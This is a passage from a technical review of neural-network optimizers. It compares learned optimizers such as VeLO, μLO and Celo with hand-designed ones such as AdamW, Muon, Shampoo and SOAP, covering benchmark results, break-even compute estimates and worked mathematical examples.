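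A minor change to a network can reverse the ranking of two optimizers. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained an image network called Wide ResNet with Nesterov momentum and AdamW, searching for the best learning rate in each case. Nesterov had the lower test error, 3.8% against 4.1%. When they changed the stride in the network's last block (the distance its filters move between positions), Nesterov's error rose to 7.3%, while AdamW's was 4.2%. The new stride had made the initial loss surface more than 30 times as sharply curved, and training became unstable at high learning rates. Adding a 1,000-step warmup brought Nesterov back to 3.8%, ahead of AdamW again.

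A paper that tested only the altered network without warmup would have correctly concluded that AdamW was far better in that setup, but the conclusion would not have held with warmup, a standard safeguard.

Dahl and colleagues also measured how much performance an optimizer loses by using one default setting for every workload. They tried 100 hyperparameter settings for each of four optimizers on eight workloads and looked for the setting whose worst result was least bad. For every optimizer, even that setting was at least 16.9% worse on some workload than the best setting for that workload. An optimizer that needs no tuning should therefore beat defaults easily. This makes it more damaging that untuned Adam beat VeLO on the training targets, and it makes VeLO's success against the same defaults on validation weaker evidence in its favor.

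### The AlgoPerf competition

MLCommons later turned the benchmark into an open competition called AlgoPerf. Ten teams submitted 18 entries, and MLCommons could score 15 of them. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 4,000 training runs from the first round.

The competition used eight workloads and six modified versions, with changes such as a different activation function. An entry that failed on a modified version lost credit for the original. Entrants competed to reach a validation target in the least time, on identical machines with eight GPUs. In the external-tuning track, each entry had five hyperparameter trials per workload, and the fastest successful one counted. In the self-tuning track, each entry had a single run with no outside tuning, but had three times the time limit. The organizers repeated everything five times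 and used the median.

Hand-designed optimizers won both tracks. Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning track with a score of 0.78, against 0.57 for the NAdamW baseline, and took about 28% less time on average. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages weights instead of following a decaying learning-rate schedule, won the self-tuning track with a score of 0.85, against 0.82 for the baseline, and took about 8% less time. No other entry in that track beat the baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW also took about 10% less time than the external-tuning baseline on the seven workloads that both completed, even though that baseline had five trials.

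Two entries in the self-tuning track were learned optimizers. Abhinav Moudgil, who later led the work on Celo and Celo2, submitted Sinv6 and Sinv6 75, which he had meta-trained on small tasks. They scored 0.09 and 0.14. Their descriptions differ only in that Sinv6 75 declared 75% of the number of steps, as VeLO Short did.

Both versions stopped with an error on Criteo and missed the targets on ResNet-50, the vision transformer and Conformer. They reached the targets on FastMRI, DeepSpeech, OGBG and translation, but the OGBG result did not count under the rules because they took more than four times as long as the fastest entry. On average they took about 2.6 to 2.7 times as long as the baseline, even assuming they would have reached every missed target just after the time limit.

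Nobody entered VeLO, so the competition shows only how far one learned optimizer, trained with little compute, fell behind. The *Celo* paper describes a later attempt that had similar trouble. Its optimizer, meta-trained for 24 GPU-hours, was unstable on AlgoPerf tasks. A hybrid of Adam's formula and Celo's learned schedule could train the networks, but its final validation results were still worse than those of the competition's winner and the tuned baseline.

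The competition's rankings were more robust than rankings from four workloads could be. When Kasimbeg and colleagues removed one workload at a time, the winner changed only when they removed OGBG, which put Schedule-Free AdamW ahead of Shampoo in the external-tuning track. However, none of the workloads was an autoregressive language model, the type that now uses much of the industry's training compute. Kasimbeg and colleagues proposed adding one in a future round.

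### When would VeLO have paid for itself?

By the break-even rule given earlier, an optimizer that saves a fraction $f$ of the compute in each run makes up for its meta-training compute $M$ once it has been used for runs that would have taken a total of $M/f$ with the baseline.

For VeLO, $M$ is 4,000 TPU-months. If VeLO saves 10% of the compute in each run, people have to use it for runs that would otherwise have taken 40,000 TPU-months in total for the savings to equal $M$. The table repeats the calculation for Celo2, which took Moudgil and colleagues 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train.

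| Fraction saved per run | Use needed to repay VeLO | Use needed to repay Celo2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400,000 TPU-months | 450 GPU-hours |
| 10% | 40,000 TPU-months | 45 GPU-hours |
| 50% | 8,000 TPU-months | 9 GPU-hours |

A few very large runs could add up to 40,000 TPU-months, but VeLO did worse on models above about 500 million parameters. Training a language model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter takes about $3\times10^{19}$ operations, or roughly a tenth of a month on one TPU v4 chip at 40% of peak speed. At a 10% saving per run, it would take about 380,000 such runs to save as much compute as was used to train VeLO.

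The saving has to be in time or money, not just in steps. If VeLO needs $1/s$ as many steps as the baseline and each step takes $1+o$ times as long, then

$$f = 1-\frac{1+o}{s}$$

With the 18% overhead measured on ImageNet, VeLO needs a 1.18-fold speedup in steps to break even on time and a 1.31-fold speedup to save 10%. The overhead can be far larger on small models, where VeLO's speedups in steps were most impressive. *Celo* reports that a step on one tiny language model took 0.71 milliseconds with Adam and 8.71 with VeLO on a V100 GPU. With a fourfold speedup in steps, VeLO would still take about three times as long as Adam on that model. On a small convolutional network, the times were 1.12 and 3.02 milliseconds, so the same speedup would save about a third of the time.

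The Edinburgh measurements give another estimate of $f$. On the OGBG training target, VeLO took 42% longer than Adam, so more use would only have added to the compute lost. On the ImageNet validation target, VeLO took 1.4% less time than NAdamW, and VeLO Short took 7.5% less. At those rates, saving as much compute as was used to train VeLO would take about 280,000 TPU-months of use with VeLO and 53,000 with VeLO Short. A better-tuned baseline could eliminate the saving.

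The strongest case for VeLO is that it can replace a hyperparameter search. Someone who would otherwise train a model five times to tune Adam, and gets an equally good result from one VeLO run of the same length, saves 80% of the compute. At that rate, VeLO must replace 5,000 TPU-months of Adam runs to save the 4,000 TPU-months used to meta-train it. But if each run takes an hour on one chip, the upper limit for the VeLOdrome tasks, each avoided search saves only four chip-hours. Meta-training used about 2.9 million chip-hours, so saving that much would take some 730,000 avoided searches. Schedule-Free AdamW now offers a way to skip tuning without any meta-training.

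The real cost to Google was lower than the market price of 4,000 TPU-months, because most of the chips would otherwise have been idle. Some of the spending also went to research that might help people build cheaper optimizers even if nobody uses VeLO. Moudgil and colleagues noted that VeLO's gains over Adam might partly or fully offset its cost, but that these gains did not extend to language models with billions of parameters. None of these papers reports how much people have used VeLO. Given its limits on model size and the mixed independent results, VeLO is unlikely to have saved as much compute as it took to train.

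Celo2 breaks even much more easily. At a 10% saving, 45 GPU-hours of ordinary training offset its 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training, and at 1% a single GPU would do so in under three weeks. Huang and colleagues measured 5 hours and 11 minutes for the meta-training on an H100, which raises the 10% figure to about 52 GPU-hours. These figures leave out failed experiments and searches over meta-training settings. The search for the earlier Celo, for instance, covered five learning rates with three random starts each. A similar search for Celo2, with fifteen runs of 4.5 hours, would raise the break-even point at a 10% saving to 675 GPU-hours, which is still tiny compared with training a large model.

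Celo2 leaves the learning rate to the user, so it can't make up for the compute used to train it by avoiding that search. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each optimizer in most of their comparisons. Any saving has to come from Celo2 training models faster than an equally tuned baseline.

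## Hand-designed optimizers from Adam to Muon

For about a decade, learned optimizers had to beat Adam or AdamW. Since 2025, many large language model developers have switched to Muon, a hand-designed optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon sets a higher standard for learned optimizers, and its quick adoption suggests that attachment to AdamW alone can't explain why they haven't caught on.

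### Which optimizers train large language models

*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2026) lists the optimizers used to train prominent large language models, including the 28 that scored highest on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Every optimizer that developers had disclosed was a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon. Leading closed laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose little about how they train their current models, so most of the evidence comes from models with published weights. A closed laboratory could be using a learned optimizer without outsiders knowing.

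Most of the leading open models are mixture-of-experts models. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router picks a few small networks, called experts, to process each token. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that most of these models now use Muon for their weight matrices. The table shows some of the recipes from 2026.

| Model | Optimizer for most weight matrices | Exceptions |
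|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Muon | AdamW for embeddings, output head, normalization weights and some small parameters |
| Kimi K3 | Muon | None listed among the weight matrices |
| GLM-5.3 | Muon | Embeddings, biases and normalization weights |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Muon | AdamW for the router |
| IQuest-Q1 | Muon | Adam for the router |
| MiMo-V2.6 | AdamW, then a variant of Muon from mid-training | AdamW for the router |
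| Nemotron 3 Ultra | AdamW | |

The GLM-5.3 entry assumes that its developer kept the recipe published for an earlier model.

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced Muon in a blog post in 2024. By July 2025, the Kimi Team had used a variant to train a model with a trillion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the loss never jumped suddenly during this training. The model's successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi.

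### How Muon works

AdamW treats a matrix of a million weights as a million separate numbers, even though the weights act together. The matrix takes in a list of numbers, stretches it by different amounts in different directions, and returns another list. These amounts are the matrix's singular values. In a typical gradient matrix, a few singular values are much larger than the rest, so a plain gradient step changes the layer mostly in a few directions. Muon makes all the singular values of its step about equal.

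*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) sets out a complete version. For a weight matrix $W$ with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, and gradient $G_t$, each step has four parts:

1. **Momentum.** Muon updates a running sum of gradients, $M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$, and computes $\mu M_t + G_t$, which gives the newest gradient a little extra weight.
2. **Orthogonalization.** Any matrix can take the form $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold directions and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. Muon replaces $\Sigma$ with ones, which leaves $UV^\top$.
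3. **Scaling.** Muon multiplies the result by $\gamma\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$, where $\gamma$ is a constant, to get $O_t$.
4. **Weight decay and step.** The new weights are $W_t = (1-\eta\lambda)W_{t-1} - \eta\, O_t$.

Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with the Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. Muon first divides the matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. It then repeats

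$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

Each iteration keeps the singular vectors unchanged and maps each singular value $s$ to $as+bs^3+cs^5$, since $(XX^\top)X = U\Sigma^3V^\top$. Jordan and colleagues chose $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$, and ran five iterations.

Suppose the momentum matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}0.55 & 0.45\\ 0.45 & 0.55\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $M$ multiplies the vector $(1, 1)$ by 1 and the vector $(1, -1)$ by 0.1, so its singular values are 1 and 0.1. Dividing $M$ by 1.005 gives the starting values in the table.

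| | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger singular value | 0.995 | 0.705 | 1.109 | 0.715 | 1.097 | 0.702 |
| Smaller singular value | 0.100 | 0.338 | 0.989 | 0.710 | 1.103 | 0.709 |

After five iterations, the two singular values differ by only 1%, and the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.705 & -0.003\\ -0.003 & 0.705\end{pmatrix}$$

The values keep moving between about 0.7 and 1.1 because these coefficients were chosen to raise small singular values quickly, even though the results are less precise. DeepSeek-V4's version runs eight such iterations and then two with the coefficients 2, −1.5 and 0.5. In this example, that would bring both values to within 0.0001 of 1.

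If the gradient stayed constant, Adam, by contrast, would divide each entry of the same matrix by its own size and return a matrix of ones. That matrix multiplies $(1,1)$ by 2 and $(1,-1)$ by 0, so the step would ignore the weaker direction even though it changes every weight by the same amount.

The scaling in part 3 corrects for the matrix's shape. After orthogonalization, the squared entries add up to $\min(n,m)$, so the typical entry has size $1/\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$. In a 4,096 by 16,384 matrix, that is 1/128. Multiplying by $\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$ brings the typical size to 1 for any shape, and a $\gamma$ of about 0.2 brings it to the usual size of an AdamW step. DeepSeek's developers rescale to reuse the settings they had tuned for AdamW.

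Orthogonalization makes no sense for biases and normalization weights, which are lists of numbers rather than matrices, so AdamW usually trains those. It often also trains the embedding table, which stores a separate vector for each token. But Adam is being used for fewer parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model whose developers replaced Adam for the embedding tables and output head with momentum followed by Sinkhorn balancing, which evens out the sizes of a matrix's rows and columns. They did this to save memory, and it also worked better than Adam. They also applied Muon separately to each attention head (one of several parallel units that relate tokens to one another), which worked better than orthogonalizing all the heads together.

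### How Shampoo and SOAP differ

Muon equalizes the directions of a single momentum matrix and keeps no other record of past gradients. Shampoo, which dates from 2018, keeps running averages of how the gradient's rows and columns vary together:

$$L_t = \beta L_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,G_tG_t^\top, \qquad R_t = \beta R_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,G_t^\top G_t$$

Shampoo's step is $L_t^{-1/4}\,G_t\,R_t^{-1/4}$. If $\beta$ is zero, each outer factor divides every singular value $\sigma$ of $G_t$ by $\sqrt{\sigma}$, so together they turn every singular value into 1 and the step is $UV^\top$, the same as Muon's. If $\beta$ is above zero, Shampoo scales each direction by its history. It takes a small step in a direction that is weak in the current gradient but has usually been strong, whereas Muon takes the same size step in every direction.

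SOAP (2024) combines Shampoo with Adam. It uses the eigenvectors of $L_t$ and $R_t$ to rotate the gradient into coordinates in which rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, applies Adam in those coordinates, and rotates the result back. For the matrix $M$ above, the rotated gradient would have 1 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so Adam, which scales each entry separately, would scale each direction separately.

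SOAP's extra record takes memory. In the version by Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, SOAP stores Adam's two averages as well as $L$, $R$ and a rotation matrix for each. For a matrix of 4,096 by 16,384, that is about five times as many numbers as AdamW stores, while Muon stores half as many as AdamW. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) gives measurements for a language model with 760 million parameters:

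| Optimizer | Validation loss | Optimizer memory relative to AdamW | Time per step relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Muon | 2.806 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 4.5 | 2.31 |

SOAP reached the lowest loss, but its steps took twice as long as Muon's.

### How much faster than AdamW?

Developers of new optimizers have often reported that their methods train language models twice as fast as AdamW. Moonshot AI made that claim for Muon in early 2025. Wen and colleagues tested such claims by tuning AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of data (about 20 tokens per parameter).

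The one-at-a-time search described earlier would have taken too much compute at every size, so they ran it in full for six combinations of model size and data. It showed which settings had to change with scale. For another six combinations, they searched only over those. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they predicted each setting $h$ from the number of parameters $N$ and tokens $D$ with a fitted curve:

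$$h(N,D) = \alpha N^{-A}D^{-B} + \beta$$

The settings predicted for AdamW gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search on a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, all multiply the gradient by matrices. Their speedup over AdamW was up to 1.4 times on the smallest model, about 1.3 times on the middle sizes and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Alternatives to AdamW that treat each weight separately had an average speedup of less than 1.2 times. At 1.2 billion parameters, NAdamW was about as fast as Muon. Models trained at that size with AdamW, NAdamW and Muon had average scores within half a point of one another on ten standard tests of language ability.

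These speedups are measured in tokens, so they don't include any extra time per step. Wen and colleagues note that a good implementation can keep this overhead below 10%, but a 10% overhead would exactly cancel a 1.1× speedup.

The speedup of the matrix methods shrank with larger models, but for a given model size it grew with the number of training tokens, more for SOAP than for Muon. Muon was the fastest at one to four times the Chinchilla amount of data, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix method, overtook it at eight times. Wen and colleagues suspect that SOAP's record of past gradients becomes more useful in long runs.

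Batch size probably matters as well. In a similar benchmark, Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that two refinements of AdamW, AdEMAMix and Mars, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement with their own results to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Mars and AdEMAMix reduce gradient noise, which helps most with small batches.

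Wen and colleagues also fitted loss curves to 16 runs and extrapolated them to 7 billion parameters, nearly six times the size of their largest model. At that size, the curves predict a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW.

### Larger models and batches

Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA tested much larger models and found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. Two of the models were mixture-of-experts models. One had 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token, and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion parameters, with 8 billion active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

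With a standard batch of 25 million tokens, the 30-billion-parameter model had a lower training loss and fewer spikes under Muon than under AdamW. The Muon-trained model scored 58.2% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 54.5% for the AdamW-trained model, and 82.5% against 79.7% on mathematics. The two models had equal coding averages.

On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon reached a lower loss with batches of 50 million tokens than AdamW did with 25 million. The Muon model scored higher on coding (63.5% against 59.0%) but lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%). The Muon run also started with small batches and gradually increased them, while the AdamW run did not, so the gains may not all come from the optimizer.

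A speedup measured in tokens also leaves out the time that larger batches can save. AdamW got worse as batches grew beyond the standard size, but Muon and SOAP remained stable with batches of up to 100 million tokens.

NVIDIA's results conflict with the forecast by Wen and colleagues, but the two studies differ in many ways. NVIDIA's batches were about 50 times as large as the typical batch in the smaller study by Wen and colleagues. NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter model also trained on 1,000 tokens per active parameter, and more data favored the matrix methods in the smaller study too. The forecast assumed a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, trained on only 20 tokens per parameter. It might still be right for that case, though few developers now train models that way.

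NVIDIA didn't search for the best learning rate for each optimizer, a weakness that Wen and colleagues set out to avoid. The team gave Muon and AdamW the same rate and relied on Muon's scaling to make their steps equally large, but the scaling is only approximate. Hernanz used it on two small models and still found that Muon's best learning rate was twice AdamW's. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Muon's best rate for fine-tuning was about a third of AdamW's. NVIDIA's results are good evidence that Muon works at this scale, but they don't show how much faster it is than a separately tuned AdamW.

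To save time, SOAP's standard code updates the rotation only every ten steps or so. It also leaves the current gradient out of the calculation. This caused temporary oscillations when training a model with 621 million parameters and made training diverge on one with 8 billion. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by updating the rotation at every step and including the current gradient. After they also changed how SOAP computes $L$ and $R$, it slightly outperformed Muon, and they recommend it wherever memory allows.

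### After fine-tuning

Developers nearly always fine-tune a model before releasing it, so pretraining loss is not what users ultimately care about. Fine-tuning teaches a model new skills but makes it forget some of what it knew. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. They pretrained models of 30 million to 600 million parameters with Muon and with AdamW, then fine-tuned them on four datasets, in about 29,000 runs. For each pretrained model, they plotted the loss on the new task against the loss on the original data and compared the best combinations that fine-tuning could reach.

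Muon always had a lower loss than AdamW after pretraining. With little pretraining data, its models were also better after fine-tuning, but with more data, AdamW's models learned the new task better and forgot less. On a dataset of mathematical questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the 30-million-parameter models and at only 10 for the 600-million-parameter models.

Li and colleagues explain this by how easily a small disturbance changes a model's answer. A language model gives every possible next token a score, known as a logit. Their measure of robustness is

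$$\frac{\text{correct logit} - \text{mean of the wrong logits}}{\text{standard deviation of the wrong logits}}$$

Suppose the wrong logits average 2 in two models. In the first, the correct logit is 10 and the wrong logits have a standard deviation of 2, so the ratio of margin to standard deviation is 8/2 = 4. In the second, the correct logit is 12 and the standard deviation is 4, so the ratio is 10/4 = 2.5. The second model has the larger margin, but more of its wrong logits come close to the correct one. In the language models, Muon had the higher ratio when pretraining data was scarce, and AdamW had the higher ratio when data was plentiful.

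They also proved a related result for a single matrix that stores random facts. After one update, plain gradient descent has a higher ratio than Muon when there are enough facts per dimension. Its advantage grows with the number of facts, towards a limit of $3\pi/8 \approx 1.18$. The proof doesn't cover AdamW or training beyond one update, though simulations of longer training showed the same trend.

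If the crossover point stays as low in larger models, AdamW would be the better choice for nearly all of them. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 tokens per parameter, or about 480 per active parameter. But 600 million parameters is far fewer than a trillion, and laboratories fine-tune their models in several stages with far more data than these experiments used. The finding justifies repeating the comparison at larger scale. It also shows that lower pretraining loss, the usual goal in meta-training for language models, may not produce the most useful model.

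### Why hand-designed rules keep their place

Muon went from a blog post to a trillion-parameter model in less than a year. This suggests that long experience with AdamW, a common explanation for the dominance of hand-designed optimizers, is only part of the reason. Still, Muon's developers kept much that was familiar, including momentum, weight decay, learning-rate schedules and AdamW itself for some parameters, so a laboratory trying Muon was changing one operation in a recipe it already knew.

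The small number of settings matters more. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW's learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size need retuning as models and datasets grow, while for Muon only the learning rate does. People also have a fair idea of what each setting does, although more from practice than from theory. Dereich and colleagues proved that, even on a simple quadratic problem, Adam reaches the minimum only if the data are symmetrically distributed. The remaining error shrinks as batches grow and as $\beta_2$ approaches 1, so it probably matters little with large batches.

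A short formula is also easier to repair. Khona and colleagues traced SOAP's divergence to an outdated rotation and corrected it. Developers who use Muon have had to control the attention logits, the scores that decide how much each token draws on the others, because these can grow until training becomes unstable. Kimi K2's developers added a rule called QK-Clip. If an attention head's largest logit passes a threshold, such as 100, the rule shrinks the two weight matrices that produce it. For a logit of 150, multiplying both matrices by 0.82 would bring it back to about 100. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another open model, also describes QK-Clip. By contrast, the VeLO team could add a weight penalty or accumulate gradients, but correcting the learned rule itself required more meta-training.

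Hand-designed optimizers also come with methods for carrying settings from small models to large ones. Besides the fitted curves of Wen and colleagues, developers commonly use a rule that multiplies the learning rate by $\sqrt{B'/B}$ when the batch size grows from $B$ to $B'$, so tripling the batch raises the learning rate by a factor of 1.73. Such rules are imperfect, as Muon's varying best learning rates show, but they give developers a starting point that a few runs can correct. Muon's adoption suggests that this helps, since its scaling was designed to let laboratories keep their AdamW settings. VeLO, a learned optimizer, has no learning rate to carry over, or to lower when a run becomes unstable.

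Easy sharding is a weaker reason. Large models are spread over many chips, and AdamW works however the weights are divided, because it updates each one separately. Muon and SOAP need whole matrices, so Khona and colleagues wrote software that assigns complete matrices to different chips and sends out the updated weights while the next computation is running. Motif 3's developers divided the work by expert, so that updating the experts required no communication. Laboratories were willing to do this engineering once they expected a benefit. Small learned rules would be easier to divide than Muon anyway, because they treat each weight separately apart from using a few summaries of its row, column or tensor.

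The compute lost in a failed run is the strongest reason for caution. At six operations per active parameter per token, training Kimi K2 took about $3\times10^{24}$ operations, roughly nine times as many as GPT-3. An optimizer with a speedup of 1.1 saves 9% of that. If a failure meant starting again from the beginning, raising the risk of failure by 9 percentage points would cancel the expected saving. Developers can usually restart from a saved checkpoint, so the real loss would be smaller, but the expected benefit is also smaller if the speedup is uncertain.

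Muon has caused failures in mixture-of-experts models. In early runs of Laguna M.1, experts stopped working one layer after another from about 450 billion tokens, until training diverged. Trinity Large had a similar collapse, and its developers made six changes at once, so nobody knows which of them helped. In Hernanz's experiments, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received four to seven times its fair share of tokens soon after the warmup. Such imbalance also occurs with AdamW. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in that layer reached about 12 times its fair share, and training later diverged.

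Laboratories nevertheless kept using Muon, because most of its problems had fixes and it had worked at the model sizes they wanted to train. There was much less evidence for learned optimizers, and VeLO had already proved unstable at 8 billion parameters.

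## Cheaper meta-training with μLO, Celo, NiNo and PyLO

Few research groups could afford to repeat VeLO's meta-training, so outsiders had little chance of correcting its faults. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers around Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, looked for cheaper methods. They meta-trained two learned optimizers, μLO in about 100 GPU-hours and Celo in about 24. NiNo uses Adam for nearly every step and occasionally predicts the weights' future values. PyLO is a software library that makes learned optimizers faster to run. Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia University co-wrote all four papers, so their results are not independent.

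### How updates should scale with width

μLO addresses VeLO's trouble with wide networks. Thérien and colleagues based it on the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules that Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced in 2021. The rules set the size of a network's starting weights and updates according to its width, so that settings tuned on a narrow network also suit a wide one.

Take a hidden layer with $n$ inputs. Each of its outputs is a weighted sum:

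$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}x_j$$

Suppose the $n$ inputs have a typical size of 1. The starting weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the output has a typical size of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ if each weight has variance $\sigma^2$. A variance of $1/n$ therefore keeps the output near 1 at any width.

The terms of an update do not cancel. The gradient of $W_{ij}$ is $x_j$ times a factor that all the weights in the row share, so each weight moves up or down according to the sign of its input. If every weight moves by $s$, all $n$ terms change the output in the same direction, by about $sn$ in total. With $s = 0.001$, the output changes by 0.13 in a layer with 128 inputs and by 8.2 in a layer with 8,192 inputs. The second change is about eight times the size of the output, so a rule that works for narrow layers can fail on wide ones.

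μP divides the update of a hidden layer by $n$:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \frac{1}{n}\,U(\text{features};\,\theta)$$

If $U$ is 0.128 for every weight, each weight moves by 0.001 in the narrow layer and by 0.000016 in the wide one, but the output changes by 0.128 in both.

The first layer doesn't need this correction, because its number of inputs depends on the data, such as the number of pixels in an image, and not on the network's width. In the last layer, μP divides the output rather than the update by $n$, which limits the effect of a step in the same way.

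| Layer | Variance of starting weights | Output multiplied by | Update multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1/n$ | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden | $1/n$ | 1 | $1/n$ |
| Output | 1 | $1/n$ | 1 |

Thérien and colleagues proved that these rules meet the conditions for μP with two learned optimizers: VeLO's design and the small per-weight network from *Practical tradeoffs*. The proof assumes that weights and inputs become aligned during training, much as in the example. It concerns the size of the steps and does not guarantee a low loss.

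With hand-designed optimizers, μP has a mixed record. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that the best learning rate carries over to wider networks, but only for networks without activation functions. *u-μP* (2024) reports that the best settings drifted with width in standard language-model training. Removing the trainable weights from the normalization layers and making weight decay independent of the learning rate restored the transfer. Several studies cited in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) found that μP helps mainly early in training unless the user adjusts weight decay.

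### What μLO gained

Thérien and colleagues meta-trained μLO on fully connected image classifiers with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024, in runs of 1,000 steps. They tested it on wider classifiers, vision transformers and language models. For comparison, they meta-trained the same optimizer designs without μP on the same tasks with the same compute. They also tuned AdamW, and Adam with μP, by trying more than 500 settings per task.

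The table gives each optimizer's average rank, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst), by training loss after 5,000 steps on five kinds of task.

| Optimizer | Width 2,048 | Largest width tested |
|---|---|---|
| μLO (small per-weight network) | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| VeLO's design with μP | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Adam with μP | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| AdamW | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Small per-weight network without μP | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| VeLO's design without μP | 6.0 | 5.8 |

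Adding μP greatly improved both learned optimizers. Without it, the small network diverged on the meta-training dataset at widths above 2,048, and on larger images at a width of only 512. This is good evidence that the wrong step size in wide layers causes failures, since the designs, tasks and compute were otherwise the same.

μLO's lead over AdamW is less convincing, because the team tuned AdamW at a width of 1,024 and kept the same settings for wider networks, although its best learning rate is known to shift with width. Adam with μP is a fairer comparison, and μLO clearly beat it on two of the widest image classifiers. On the language model and vision transformer, μLO outperformed or nearly matched the best hand-designed optimizer.

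μP's theory covers width alone, yet the learned optimizers also became more stable on deeper networks and longer runs. They trained networks with 16 layers, about five times as many as in meta-training, and kept lowering the loss for 25,000 steps, 25 times the meta-training horizon. Without μP, they became unstable, diverged or stopped making progress on some of these tasks. The team suspects that steadier signals inside the network explain the improvement but did not establish the cause.

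In a longer test, Janson, Thérien and colleagues (2026) used μLO in *PyLO* to train an 86-million-parameter vision transformer on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. Training diverged after 65,000 steps, with a best validation accuracy of 62%, compared with 77% for tuned Adam. Adding an ordinary cosine schedule kept μLO stable to the end and raised its accuracy to 71%, so its control of the step size was part of the problem.

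Thérien and colleagues tested no network wider than 8,192 and meta-trained only on fully connected image classifiers. In slides for a talk, they also compared μLO with the released VeLO. μLO did better on tasks like those in its meta-training, but VeLO did better on unfamiliar ones, so fixing the scaling with width didn't make up for the variety of tasks in VeLO's meta-training. Huang and colleagues have proposed combining their learned optimizer with μP or with CompleteP, a related method that also covers depth.

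### Celo's separate rule and schedule

Celo's designers divided the optimizer into an update rule and a schedule, as people do when they combine Adam with a cosine decay. The update rule is a small network like the ones VeLO applies to each weight, but all tensors share the same one. The schedule comes from a single LSTM with 64 units, which sets the overall step size for the whole model. It receives only the fraction of training completed and measures of whether the loss is falling. If the LSTM's output is $o_t$, the change to a tensor $p$ is

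$$\Delta p = \alpha e^{o_t}\times 0.001\, d\, e^{0.001 m}\,\lVert p\rVert$$

Here $d$ and $m$ are the direction and magnitude from the small network, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponential lets the schedule change the step size by large factors.

Meta-training had two stages. The first trained the update rule without a schedule, and the second froze that rule and trained the LSTM. Training both together overfitted to the four meta-training tasks, which were all classifiers with 32 hidden units for images of 8 by 8 pixels. Runs lasted at most 2,000 steps and, like VeLO's, rescaled the weights by random factors between 0.001 and 1,000. Meta-training used PES to estimate gradients and took less than 24 hours on one GPU.

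To combine results from tasks with different losses, *Celo* divides the final loss of the best tuned Adam run by that of the optimizer under test. A score above 1 means the optimizer beat Adam. The main measure is the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 4.0. The 4.0 raises the ordinary mean to 1.4, while the interquartile mean is 1.15.

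Dropping the bottom quarter also hides failures, so the team added a second measure, the optimality gap, which is how far the average falls below 1 when every score above 1 is counted as 1. In the example, the two runs below 1 fall short by 0.8 and 0.1, so the gap is 0.9/8, or about 0.11.

Neither measure makes scores comparable across tasks. Lowering the loss from 0.12 to 0.10 scores 1.2, and so does lowering it from 6 to 5, which would be a very large improvement for a language model.

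The Celo evaluation used 17 tasks from VeLOdrome, with 2,000 steps per run. The speedup column shows the interquartile mean of the speedup over Adam, measured in steps. A run that never reached Adam's final loss counts as zero speedup.

| Learned optimizer | Meta-training compute | Loss score | Optimality gap | Speedup over tuned Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celo | 24 GPU-hours | 1.20 | 0.01 | 1.86 |
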